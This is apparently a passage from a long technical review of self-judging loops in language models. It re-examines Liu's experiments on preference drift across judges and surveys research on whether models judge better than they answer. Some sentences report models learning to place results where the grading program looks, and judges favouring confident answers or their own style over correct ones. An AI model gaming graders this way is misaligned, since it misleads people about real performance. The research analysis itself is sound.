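$$\text{PCI} = \sqrt{11 \sum_k w_k^2 - 1}.$$

The index is 0 when all 11 strategies have equal weight and 3.16 when one strategy has all the weight. In Liu's first experiment, GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-chat for 16 rounds that alternated between text and visual tasks. The step-by-step strategy finished with 48.4 percent of the weight and citing evidence with 19.2 percent, while the other nine had between 1 and 6 percent each. The squares of the published weights add up to 0.2858, for which the formula gives 1.464, the same index that Liu reports.

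The three visual strategies together fell from 27 percent of the weight to 9.1 percent. Liu hypothesises that human raters' feedback had trained GPT-4o to favour structured answers, and that the judge defaults to a familiar format when it can't assess visual reasoning. The experiment doesn't test either hypothesis.

Liu reports an index of 0.461 for self-judging and an average of 0.716 for a simulated judge that flips a coin. Because the self-judging index was below chance, Liu inferred that self-judging might preserve variety. That inference did not hold in a follow-up audit, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), where ten self-judged runs of 16 rounds averaged 0.741, about the same as coin flips.

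### What happened with five judges

Liu's main comparison used DeepSeek-chat as actor throughout and changed the judge:

| Judge | Runs | Rounds per phase | $\gamma$, text to visual | $\gamma$, visual to text | Runs with exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with real images | 10 | 30 | 1.145 | 0.937 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 30 | 1.176 | 1.089 | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 30 | 1.059 | 1.008 | 0% |
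| gui-plus | 10 | 50 | 0.273 | 0.341 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-chat (self-judging) | 30 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 97% |

The only evidence for the stability view is the contrast between the table's first three rows and its last. With self-judging, 29 of 30 runs gave exactly zero in both directions. The remaining run gave 0.996 and 0.683, so the averages in the table, including the 0.033, come entirely from that one run's strong transfer.

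Alongside these results, Liu reports small effect sizes that compare transfer from text to visual tasks with transfer in the opposite direction under the same judge. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, is 0.07 for self-judging, 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. A value of 0.07 means that neither direction was noticeably stronger when DeepSeek judged itself. None of these values measures the difference between self-judging and judging by another model, although a reader could easily interpret them that way.

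Direction seemed to matter in a single early run with GPT-4o, where $\gamma$ was 0.847 from visual to text and 0.832 from text to visual. The difference disappeared when Liu repeated the experiment, although the abstract still presents it as an asymmetry. In the same early run, text training alone favoured synthesizing several viewpoints and visual training alone favoured working step by step, but after training on both, the agent preferred synthesis for visual tasks and step-by-step answers for text. This reversal could have happened because the strategy favoured in the first phase kept its lead, since a strategy that starts with a high weight keeps getting drawn.

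Liu tested self-judging only with DeepSeek in this test, not with GPT-4o or Qwen. The last row therefore differs from the others both in which model judges and in whether that model is also the actor. In later measurements reported in *EPC*, DeepSeek judged answers written by Qwen, and $\gamma$ from text to visual was 0.893 over five runs, so DeepSeek does not produce zeros with every actor. This result is consistent with self-judging having a special effect, but also with something having gone wrong in the self-judged runs, since the later runs used DeepSeek's official service on a different date.

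Liu also treated zeros differently depending on the judge. With DeepSeek as its own judge, zeros were the main finding. An experiment with Qwen-plus as judge was planned for 30 runs, but an unpaid API account interrupted it after seven. Five of the seven gave non-zero coefficients, with averages of 1.119 and 0.988. Liu called these five the valid runs and left out the other two.

### GPT-4o in May, in June and on June 27

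In June, Liu repeated the GPT-4o condition from May with the same procedure and model version. The eight May runs had averaged 1.176 from text to visual tasks, but all eight June runs gave exactly zero in both directions. Liu concluded that a silent update to GPT-4o was the only plausible explanation, and made the instability of commercial judges the main message of the audit.

The effect returned on June 27, when Liu reached the same version of GPT-4o through another reseller. Five new runs gave 1.254 from text to visual and 0.948 in the other direction. Another five runs, with equal steps of 0.06 for wins and losses, gave 1.007 and 1.114. An earlier batch with equal steps had produced eight zeros, which the audit now attributes to version drift too.

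The update theory requires GPT-4o to have lost its preferences and regained them within weeks, under a version name that is supposed to identify a fixed model. A fault at the first reseller, or in the program that handled its replies, would explain the same sequence more simply. Liu considers the resellers mainly as a possible cause of the strong coupling, and takes the June 27 result as proof that they weren't the cause. That result is at least as relevant to the zeros. *EPC* notes that nobody has repeated the GPT-4o measurements through OpenAI's own service.

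The audit also has a larger Qwen-plus condition of 30 runs, 83 percent of which gave zero. The averages were 0.187 and 0.165. Liu reads this as a sign that strong coupling in small samples tends to disappear in larger ones, and compares it with an unrelated study of classifiers in which rankings changed with sample size.

There is reason to doubt that reading. The five runs that Liu kept from the interrupted experiment averaged 1.119 and 0.988 in the two directions. Adding 25 zeros brings those averages to 0.187 and 0.165, the same as the audit's. The audit describes its 30 runs as a separate measurement of a June version, and the match could be a coincidence. But the zeros may instead stand for runs that failed or never took place, in which case the 83 percent would be the share of runs without a result and couldn't be used to assess Qwen as a judge.

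### Whether the printed rule can produce the published numbers

The calculations in this subsection are this reference's own arithmetic, using only the published rules and figures.

The first experiment had 16 rounds, so the most one-sided outcome is that a single strategy is drawn and wins all 16 times. Its weight relative to the others then grows by a factor of $1.08^{16}$, or 3.43. This gives it a share of 3.43 / (3.43 + 10), or 25.5 percent, and a concentration index of 0.57, the highest the rule allows. Liu reports a share of 48.4 percent and an index of 1.464. The simulated coin-flip judge's index, 0.716, is also above the maximum.

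The audit links the same published weights to a run of 30 rounds, but this doesn't resolve the problem. Thirty straight wins would give the leader a share of 50.2 percent and an index of 1.43, which is below 1.464. They would also leave no wins for the runner-up, which finished with 19.2 percent. Reaching all 11 published weights from an equal start would take more than 130 rounds.

*EPC* gives a different rule, which adds 0.08 to the drawn strategy's weight after a win and subtracts 0.04 after a loss, then rescales. These steps are far larger than those of the multiplying rule. One win lifts a strategy from 9.1 to 15.8 percent, rather than to 9.7 percent. Sixteen straight wins lift it to 73 percent, so the rule can easily produce a weight of 48.4 percent. Nine wins and seven losses would leave any strategy that the agent never drew at about 6 percent, and three of the 11 published weights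 are 6.0 percent.

The coin-flip baseline also fits. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared weights. If we ignore Liu's lower limit of 0.001 on each weight, one coin-flip round under the adding rule multiplies the average of $1 - S$ by 0.9964. That average starts at 10/11, so after 16 rounds $S$ averages 0.142. The corresponding index is 0.75, and the average index should be slightly lower, close to the reported 0.716.

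Most likely, Liu's program used the adding rule and the main paper describes it wrongly. That would not invalidate the measurements, but it would make a high $\gamma$ much less informative. $S$ averages about 0.18 after 30 coin-flip rounds and about 0.27 after 60. The phase 3 table has been through 60 rounds and the phase 2 table through 30, with no draws in common. The average squared distance between two such tables is $0.27 + 0.18 - 2/11$, or about 0.27. Dividing by 0.18 and taking the square root gives a $\gamma$ of about 1.2.

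So a judge with no preferences would produce roughly the coupling that Liu measured with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Those judges may still have had real preferences, which could also produce values near 1, but a $\gamma$ of 1.1 alone can't show that preferences learned on text have affected visual tasks. Liu simulated a coin-flip judge for the concentration index but doesn't report its $\gamma$, which would be the baseline for this comparison.

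The unequal length of training can distort $\gamma$ even when chance plays no part. Suppose a judge has the same preference for text and images, and the agent draws the preferred strategy in every round. Under the multiplying rule, the strategy reaches 50 percent after 30 rounds and 91 percent after 60, so $\gamma$ is 0.82, which would count as substantial transfer on Liu's scale. Under the adding rule, $\gamma$ is only 0.09, because the strategy already has 91 percent after the first 30 rounds.

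Liu ran a control in which both phases used the same kind of task. The divergence was 0.049 for text followed by text and 0.119 for visual followed by visual, compared with about 0.21 between text and visual tasks in a related test. This is some evidence that the change of task matters, but judging by the totals Liu gives, the control had only about three runs. Liu also doesn't say whether the comparison table came from a separate run. If the program compared a table with its own earlier state, the two would have started out identical and would naturally stay closer together.

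### Why self-judging might give exactly zero

Liu's first explanation is that a model judging its own work may be more tolerant, accepting many different strategies as valid because all the answers come from a familiar source, while GPT-4o is judging another model's answers and applies its own preferences without this tolerance. This resembles self-preference, but DeepSeek-chat wrote both answers in every comparison, so a bias toward its own writing would cancel out.

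Tolerance also predicts the wrong value of $\gamma$. The judge has to answer A or B, so if it rates both answers equally, its choice will be close to random. Random choices still change the weights in every round, and under the adding rule they lead to a $\gamma$ of about 1.2.

Another possible reason for a small $\gamma$ is that the agent settles on one strategy so completely that nothing is left to transfer. Liu proposes this for gui-plus, where each phase had 50 rounds and seven of ten runs gave zero. But in the calculation above, even an agent that drew one winning strategy in every round had a $\gamma$ of 0.09 after phases of 30 rounds. The 16-round self-judged runs in Liu's audit also ended with an index of 0.741, far below the 3.16 of an agent with a single strategy.

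The audit favours a third explanation, a *floor effect*, in which DeepSeek is too poor a judge to tell the strategies apart and so never forms preferences that could carry over. Liu tested DeepSeek's judgement on 20 questions with known answers, comparing how often each strategy won with how often its answers were right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 0.31, and Liu concluded that DeepSeek's preferences don't track correctness. The concentration of a run's weights was also uncorrelated with the accuracy of its answers ($r$ = −0.04).

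The calibration error is weak evidence for this. The actor answered 93 percent of the questions correctly, so most strategies must have been about equally accurate. A fair judge would then let each strategy win about half of its comparisons with the baseline. That win rate is 0.43 away from the actor's accuracy, so a fair judge could easily score worse than DeepSeek did. Questions this easy also leave few mistakes for a good judge to catch.

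The strategies barely changed the answers, which is a better reason to think that the judge had little basis for telling the strategies apart. Liu compared the vocabulary of 60 answers and found that two answers written with the same strategy shared 6.6 percent of their words, while two written with different strategies shared 6.1 percent. The topic affected the vocabulary far more than the instruction did. But a judge that can't tell the strategies apart ends up guessing, which would produce an index near the coin-flip level. The ten self-judged runs show such an index, whereas 29 runs have a $\gamma$ of exactly zero. The floor effect can't explain those 29 runs, for the same reason that tolerance can't.

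Exact zeros are hard to obtain in any run where each round changes a weight. Under the multiplying rule, they are impossible. The phase 3 table includes 30 more updates than the phase 2 table, and the two can match only if the extra updates fall equally on all 11 strategies, which can't happen because 30 isn't divisible by 11. Under the adding rule, an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence, and it would have to happen twice in each of 29 runs.

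If, on the other hand, no round changed a weight, all four tables keep their equal starting weights and every difference between them is zero. Under the rules in *EPC*, a verdict that the program can't read as A or B counts as a tie and leaves the table unchanged. The judge may write at most ten tokens, so a judge that begins with a few words of explanation could fail to give a readable verdict in every round. Failed API calls could have the same effect, depending on how the program handled them. A programming error that saved one table four times could also produce the zeros.

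The results across judges fit this better than they fit gradual differences in stability. If some judges merely caused less transfer, their runs should cluster around lower values. Instead, runs are either at zero or close to 1:

| Judge | Runs above zero | Their average $\gamma$, text to visual | Their average $\gamma$, visual to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 of 8 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o, June | 0 of 8 | – | – |
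| gui-plus, 50 rounds | 3 of 10 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| Qwen-plus, audit | 5 of 30 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-chat (self-judging) | 1 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The only self-judged run that produced any transfer looks much like a run with another judge. The audit also mentions a test with GPT-4o that ended with a concentration index and an accuracy of 0.0, and excludes it as a data artifact. An index of zero means all the weights were still equal after 16 rounds, so the procedure ran to the end at least once without recording anything.

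Two details point the other way. Liu lists 10,800 API calls for the self-judged condition, which suggests that the calls went through. But that is exactly three for each of the 3,600 rounds, so it may be the planned number, and it doesn't tell us whether the program could read the verdicts. The main paper's formula also treats anything other than a win as a loss, so under that formula an unreadable verdict would still have changed a weight. The arithmetic shows that the published zeros are very unlikely to come from tables that changed every round, but not why the tables failed to change. The program, the saved weights and the judge's raw replies could settle the matter. Even just the concentration index after phase 1 of each run would help a lot, because an index of zero there would mean that the agent had not learned anything from text.

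Exact zeros also appear elsewhere in this research. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studies whether a judge's bias can spread through an agent's stored memories to later agents. A bias towards long answers spread strongly, while a bias towards authority had a coefficient of 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs. The paper concludes that only some types of bias spread. That may be right, but a result this uniform needs the same check that something was recorded.

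### Agents that judge one another

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, studied groups of three agents that judge each other's answers, and the results are hard to reconcile with the view that self-judging prevents drift. In one set-up, all three agents were DeepSeek-chat, but one was prompted to favour structured answers, one to be balanced and one to favour evidence. Here $\gamma$ is instead the relative distance between an agent's weights before and after 20 rounds of judgement by another agent, and there is no change of modality.

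The values ranged from 0.157 to 0.352. They can't be compared with the earlier coefficients, but they are not zero, so DeepSeek's verdicts on its own answers did change the table when the program recorded them. An agent whose weights change this way on text tasks could carry those changes over to visual tasks.

The experiment also compared single-model groups with mixed groups. Liu arranges the coefficients in a matrix with ones on the diagonal and uses its largest eigenvalue to measure how strongly preferences spread through the group. This value was 1.296 for a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, and between 1.299 and 1.498 for groups of DeepSeek agents, with the highest value when all three agents had the same neutral prompt. Liu concludes that preferences shared by copies of one model drive the spread more than instructions do, and that giving judges different roles can offer some protection.

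This is almost the reverse of the main paper's advice, in which using the same model as judge was the protection. Both could be true, since one experiment concerns a change of task and the other concerns how preferences pass between agents. But if DeepSeek agents readily take on preferences from one another, it is harder to believe that a DeepSeek agent takes on none from itself. Liu's description of eigenvalues above 1 as a "cascade" adds little, because any positive coefficient pushes the eigenvalue above 1, as the paper acknowledges.

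Kim and Choi found that a judge's preferences pass to a student more easily when both are the same model. This also seems to conflict with immunity to drift, but only loosely, because Kim and Choi trained model weights, while Liu's experiments left the model unchanged. Liu's results concern a table of strategies, so they can't show whether self-judging would keep a retrained model stable.

### Making the judge less decisive

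If strong coupling comes partly from weak or random verdicts, giving uncertain verdicts less influence should reduce it. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) tries this by having the judge give the probability $c$ that the drawn strategy's answer is better, instead of picking a winner. The program then changes the strategy's weight by $0.08 \times (2c - 1)$, so a probability of 1 adds 0.08, 0.6 adds 0.016, and 0.5 changes nothing. A statistical correction based on the ten most recent verdicts adjusts the judge's probabilities.

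Over five pairs of runs, each with and without the change, the results were as follows:

| | $\gamma$, text to visual | $\gamma$, visual to text | JSD, text to visual | JSD, visual to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0.924 | 1.580 | 0.196 | 0.341 |
| Stated probability | 0.744 | 0.806 | 0.108 | 0.113 |
| Reduction | 20% | 49% | 45% | 67% |

The paper's text repeatedly gives the reduction in $\gamma$ as 23 to 31 percent, which doesn't match its table. The abstract and results also name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as actor and GLM5.2 as judge, while the description of the experiment names DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. All four measures fell, but the size of the effect is uncertain given these inconsistencies and the five runs.

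Liu attributes the improvement to filtering out weak preferences. About 31 percent of the stated probabilities lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and these now had almost no influence. But the change also makes most updates much smaller, so the agent learns more slowly. The weights stay closer to their equal starting values in every phase, so the tables differ less from one another. Reducing the step size would also lower $\gamma$, without changing the quality of the judge's verdicts.

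A control with steps of 0.06 for both wins and losses partly tests this. Its coefficients were 0.868 and 1.024, and the reductions shrink to 14 and 21 percent when measured against them. But 0.06 is still nearly four times the step that a probability of 0.6 produces. A fair comparison would match the average step size in the two versions, then check whether the agent with the calibrated judge still learned to prefer the strategies that give better answers. Liu doesn't measure answer quality in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the agent ignores only noise or its judge's preferences altogether.

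## Whether a model judges better than it answers

Liu's experiments measure how an agent's preferences change, but not whether its answers improve. A self-judging loop can improve a model's answers only if the model recognizes good answers more reliably than it produces them. The hopeful view is that it does, while the sharpening view is that the judge has no information beyond what the actor's probabilities reflect. A judge with more information could pick out right answers that the actor gives only occasionally.

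### Measuring the advantage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's answers improve when its own grades filter or reweight them. This *judging advantage*, usually called the generation-verification gap, is

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \tilde\pi}\big[u(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[u(x,y)\big], \qquad \tilde\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(\hat u(x,y)\big).$$

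Here $\pi$ is the actor and $u(x,y)$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. $\hat u$ is the same model's grade for the answer, and $w$ turns that grade into a weight. A filter sets $w$ to 1 for grades above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Setting $w = e^{\hat u/\beta}$ gives the ideal reinforcement learning update from the section on sharpening. Measuring the advantage requires no training, so anyone with some reference answers can do it before running a loop.

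Suppose an actor is right 40 percent of the time, and as judge it accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64 percent of the accepted answers are right and the advantage is 24 points. If it instead accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it accepts 20 right and 30 wrong, so the share of right answers stays at 40 percent and the advantage is zero. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 80/30 in the first example.

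That ratio has to be much higher when right answers are rare. If the actor is right 1 percent of the time, the same judge raises the share only to 2.6 percent, because it accepts so many wrong answers. To reach 45 percent, the judge could accept no more than 1 percent of wrong answers.

A judge's accuracy is a poor measure of its advantage over the actor. In the example, a judge that rejects every answer is right 60 percent of the time, compared with the actor's 40 percent, but it selects nothing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) avoids this problem in its main tests by giving right and wrong answers equal weight, so a judge that gives every answer the same verdict scores 50 percent.

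### Puzzles and facts

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet had instruction training. The table shows accuracy and judging advantage for three Qwen2 models on factual questions from Natural Questions and on small Sudoku puzzles:

| Model size | Facts, accuracy | Facts, advantage | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
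| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

To solve a 4-by-4 Sudoku, the actor must fill the grid so that every row, column and box contains each number once. The judge only has to check those 12 groups one at a time. Filtering nearly tripled the 72B model's accuracy, to about 26 percent, but the 7B model gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning ability to carry out the check, and that pre-training probably includes plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

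There is no such procedure for factual recall. A model asked who wrote a song either has the association or doesn't, and it uses the same memory to judge a proposed name. The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the factual scores use the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct", while the Sudoku judge reasons in writing first. Reasoning may sometimes help a model recall a name, but the model can't derive the name from the question.

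Davidson and colleagues found an exception for half-learned facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could state it, though the gap between the two abilities usually disappeared with enough training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These two models could neither recognize nor recall the most obscure facts, could recognize but not recall facts with somewhat better coverage, and could do both for the facts with the best coverage.

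These results are compatible with the near-zero advantage on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues show the judge the right answer, whereas a self-judging loop shows it only what the actor wrote, which may not include the right answer.

They also distinguish a third kind of advantage, which they call aesthetic. A model can prefer a stronger model's prose to its own without being able to write as well. Many of the loops described earlier, including that of Yuan and colleagues, depend on this ability. It is the hardest to measure because there is no reference answer for deciding, for example, which of two explanations of tides is better.

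### Whether larger models have more of it

On school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that almost no judging method gave the smallest models an advantage. The gain on each prompt, divided by the distance to a perfect score, grew steadily with pre-training computation, provided that the judge reasoned in writing before giving a score. The gain in percentage points showed no such trend.

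*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports almost the opposite. Self-judging brought little gain on any task, and stronger models were less useful as judges of their own answers but more useful as judges of another model family's. Part of the explanation may be that when a self-judging model grows, both the judge and the actor get larger. Song and colleagues varied the two separately and found that a larger judge adds more to a given actor, while a larger actor gains less from a given judge because its mistakes are harder to detect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* adds that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training for reasoning can strengthen this bias. Song and colleagues' main experiments used models without such training, so the 2025 finding is probably the better guide to current models. In their survey, Yang and colleagues likewise call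 the advantage of judging over answering "illusory" in some settings, citing work that doubts whether models are any better at telling their own answers apart than at producing a good first one.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares model sizes in a more controlled way. It uses puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. The judge marks each solution several times. A solution can be the winner in a DPO pair if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, and the loser if the share of "incorrect" verdicts does.

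One round of this raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 from 7.8 to 8.4 percent at 1 billion parameters, from 31.0 to 40.7 at 4 billion, and from 47.5 to 51.1 at 12 billion. Each result comes from the best of four thresholds, and the other three made the smallest model worse. The 12B model reached 52.8 percent when it also revised its rejected solutions and trained on rejected attempts paired with their accepted revisions, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with reference answers in place of the judge. The 1B model gained nothing from revision and often turned right solutions into wrong ones.

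The advantage was smaller outside these puzzles. After training on 20,000 problems that included proofs and science questions, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on MATH500 and did not improve on GSM8K's school math problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't distinguish plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though the change of training problems may also have contributed.

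### Why the advantage fades

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own filtered answers to GSM8K, the models' advantage in judging over answering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell about as quickly at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion. Qi and colleagues' 4B model went from 31.0 percent to 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 over three rounds, so each round added much less than the one before. Its judging had become more accurate after the first round, so worse judging can't explain the shrinking gains.

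A better explanation is that a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In the worked example, suppose the 18 wrong answers the judge accepted are of a kind it always accepts. After one round of training, the actor gives only answers the judge accepts, and 64 percent of them are right. The next round gains nothing because the judge no longer rejects anything. If the judge's mistakes were random each time, the same acceptance rates would raise accuracy to 83 percent in the second round and 93 percent in the third. The rapid fading of gains suggests that real judges are closer to the first case. Polling the judge several times, as Qi and colleagues do, averages out its random mistakes but leaves the repeated ones.

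The results for different types of verdict are also consistent with this. When the judge's grade was the probability of the word "Correct", which stays the same each time the model judges the same answer, the 7B model's advantage vanished after one round. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, which the model samples anew each time, some of the advantage lasted longer.

Some of the apparent gain in such loops comes from answer formatting rather than judging. After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their original accuracy plus their measured advantage. Song and colleagues found that this excess arose because the trained models had learned to put the result where the test program looked for it. The chance of finding at least one right answer in many attempts fell, possibly because the judge had rejected rare but correct answers.

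Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the fading with a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dU_A}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_J}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k\,(U_A - U_J) - b$$

$U_A$ is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and $U_J$ is its uncertainty about the answers it selects as judge. Lower values count as better. Both fall because of the gap between them. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the actor catches up, and the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate $k(\alpha - \beta)$. For example, suppose $b = 0$, $U_A$ starts at 10 and $U_J$ starts at 6. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, both end at 2. If the judge never improves, so that $\beta = 0$, $U_A$ stops at 6. This agrees with Simonds and colleagues' suspicion that their frozen judge had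 limited how far the model could improve.

The curves fit ten passes of training on Phi-4-mini with an $R^2$ above 0.9, and the model's accuracy on the MATH problems it trained on rose from 30 to 45 percent. But many smooth curves that level off would fit ten points. A more serious problem is that $U_A$ and $U_J$ measure confidence. The judge discards answers with low grades and then picks the remaining answer with the highest per-token probability under the model, so $U_J$ would tend to be lower than $U_A$ even if the grades were random. A shrinking gap may therefore reflect only sharpening. The equations also imply, oddly, that an actor that starts at 10 ends at 2, while one that starts at 8 with the same judge ends at 4, so the actor that starts weaker ends up stronger.

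### Agreement between answers and verdicts

For the loop to correct errors, the model as judge has to disagree with its own most likely answer in some cases and usually be right when it does. If it accepted exactly the answer it was most likely to give, it would be perfectly consistent, but filtering would only reinforce that answer. Random disagreement doesn't help either, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their loop on Mistral-7B.

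Davidson and colleagues found a case where models answered correctly but judged incorrectly. They taught models an invented fact, then changed the answer and trained only on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they still accepted the old one too. Suppose such a model gives the new answer 95 percent of the time and the old one 5 percent. If it accepts both equally often as a judge, the accepted answers keep the same 95-to-5 ratio, so self-judging can't remove the outdated answer.

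As the models trained further on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined slowly and levelled off. In principle, self-judging could help a model recover a fact it recognizes but can no longer state reliably, as long as it still sometimes writes the right answer. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether a model can learn anything from itself

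One objection to self-judging is that a model can't add information by grading its own work. Song and colleagues accept a version of this, and say we shouldn't expect improvement to continue indefinitely without new information. The objection is correct for missing facts. If nothing in the training data gave the result of a lottery draw, the model can't find it by grading its own guesses.

But models also get many questions wrong because they use too little computation to answer them. A question asking for the two prime factors of 8,633 contains all the information needed to answer it, yet a model that replies at once will probably get it wrong. If the model uses more computation to propose many pairs and multiply each one out, it can recognize 89 × 97 as the answer. Training on the selected answer can then teach the model to give directly what it previously had to search for. This gain is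 limited to answers that the search can reach and the judge can confirm.

### Searching with the model's own comparisons

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, tested how far such a search can go without changing any weights. Their procedure works on one problem at a time:

1. The model writes a first set of solutions.
2. It compares pairs of them, each in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the comparison doesn't count.
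3. A statistical model gives every solution a quality $\theta$, such that solution $i$ beats solution $j$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. A difference of 1 means a 73 percent chance of winning. The procedure also estimates how uncertain each $\theta$ is, and spends further comparisons on solutions that could still be the best.
4. The model reads several good solutions along with their estimated qualities and writes new ones. Then the comparisons resume.

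On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, Gemma 3 4B rose from 57 percent to 90 percent within ten generations of 12 new solutions each, and to 94 percent by the 64th generation. The next-best method, which revises a single best solution, finished about 22 points lower.

Karlekar and colleagues also had the model choose among independent solutions using the same kind of pairwise verdicts. This did only about as well as a majority vote, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. The verdicts seem to have helped mainly by determining which solutions the model built on. The setting was also favourable, because with four answer options, a large pool of solutions is likely to contain the right letter.

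With Karlekar and colleagues' method, the larger Gemma 3 27B solved 37.4 percent of 99 programming problems, over 12 points more than with two other iterative methods. This is weaker evidence for self-judging, because the procedure also used results from each problem's few public tests. Choosing among independent programs was competitive on these problems. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method would amplify a systematic bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

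### A judge that carries out checks

A judge can also obtain information that the actor's answer doesn't contain. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that do office work, such as updating customer records or preparing a budget. A judge that only looks at a workbook's headings may approve it, but one that opens the cells can recalculate the totals. In this study, the actor and judge are the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with separate written instructions, checklists and skills.

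For each task, the agent makes two attempts in each of three rounds. The judge inspects the resulting files and records, and an editor, also run on the same model, uses the findings to propose better instructions for the agent or the judge. New judging instructions are adopted only if a reviewer, comparing the reports that the old and new versions produce on the same attempts, prefers the new version in both orders of presentation. New agent instructions are adopted only if an attempt that used them wins its comparisons.

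The scores below are pass rates for workflow tasks (AutomationBench) and banking dialogues (τ³ Banking), and average quality ratings for professional documents (GDPval):

| | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial judge | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Full method | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Full method without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
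| Full method with fixed judging instructions | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |

The difference between the first two rows directly measures the judging advantage, which is between 5 and 9 points. Better judging instructions increased it. On AutomationBench, the final judge's choices from the same six attempts passed 4.6 points more often than the initial judge's. The full method leads the best of six by 5.8 points, so most of that lead may come from choosing better rather than from acting better.

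The contribution of each component is less certain. Removing the inspections lowered the score on AutomationBench by 2.7 points, and keeping the judge's instructions fixed lowered it by 1.6, but three runs of the same method typically differed by nearly 2 points. Neither drop is convincing alone, though each change lowered the average on all three sets of tasks.

Lin and colleagues say the method works without external feedback, meaning benchmark scores or reference answers. But the contents of a file or a customer record still come from outside the model, which chooses what to inspect but doesn't determine what it finds, so the objection about missing information doesn't apply to this judge. In one task, the judge opened a spreadsheet that the actors had reported unavailable, and the next attempt used the same operation to finish the job. In another, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business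 date and chose a failed attempt.

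## When learning carries over to other tasks and modalities

A model uses many of the same weights for every task, so training it on its own judgements also affects how it handles problems it never trained on. It may get better at those problems, or it may pick up a bias from many problems at once that makes its answers to all of them worse. Learning might also carry over between modalities. For example, a model that judges pictures well could learn to draw better ones. Liu's experiments with text and visual tasks can't show whether this happens, because they left the model's weights unchanged.

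### Training on wrong answers and improving elsewhere

He and colleagues picked six MATH500 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's most confident answer was usually wrong. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem for 100 passes, using the same confidence reward as in their 25-problem experiment. The training reinforced the wrong answers. They then tested the copies on two problems that none had trained on, and the greedy answers to both went from wrong to right.

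The two test problems were unusually favourable. They are the same two on which the model's answers changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, where its most confident samples were usually correct already. Any training that makes the model more confident in general could therefore have corrected its answers without teaching it any mathematics. He et al. similarly conclude that sharpening helps on an unseen problem if the model's confidence matches correctness on that problem.

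If so, harm should carry over in the same way. The earlier experiment also included a problem that the model got right before training and wrong after. Testing the six copies on it would show whether training elsewhere can spoil a correct answer as easily as it can fix a wrong one.

In a larger experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and chose 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 percent of the samples. They then trained on majority votes among eight samples. In a few early steps one or two of the votes were right, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competition problems still rose, although nearly every reward had gone to a wrong answer.

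The model can't have learned correct solutions from those rewards. It may have become more confident in general, as in the smaller experiment, or learned to present its answers better. Voting requires a final answer that a program can extract, and a base model without instruction training often fails to give one. He and colleagues cite other work that attributes the early gains of label-free training to correct formatting, and Ding notes that even random rewards help some base models. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show how much the votes contributed.

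### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

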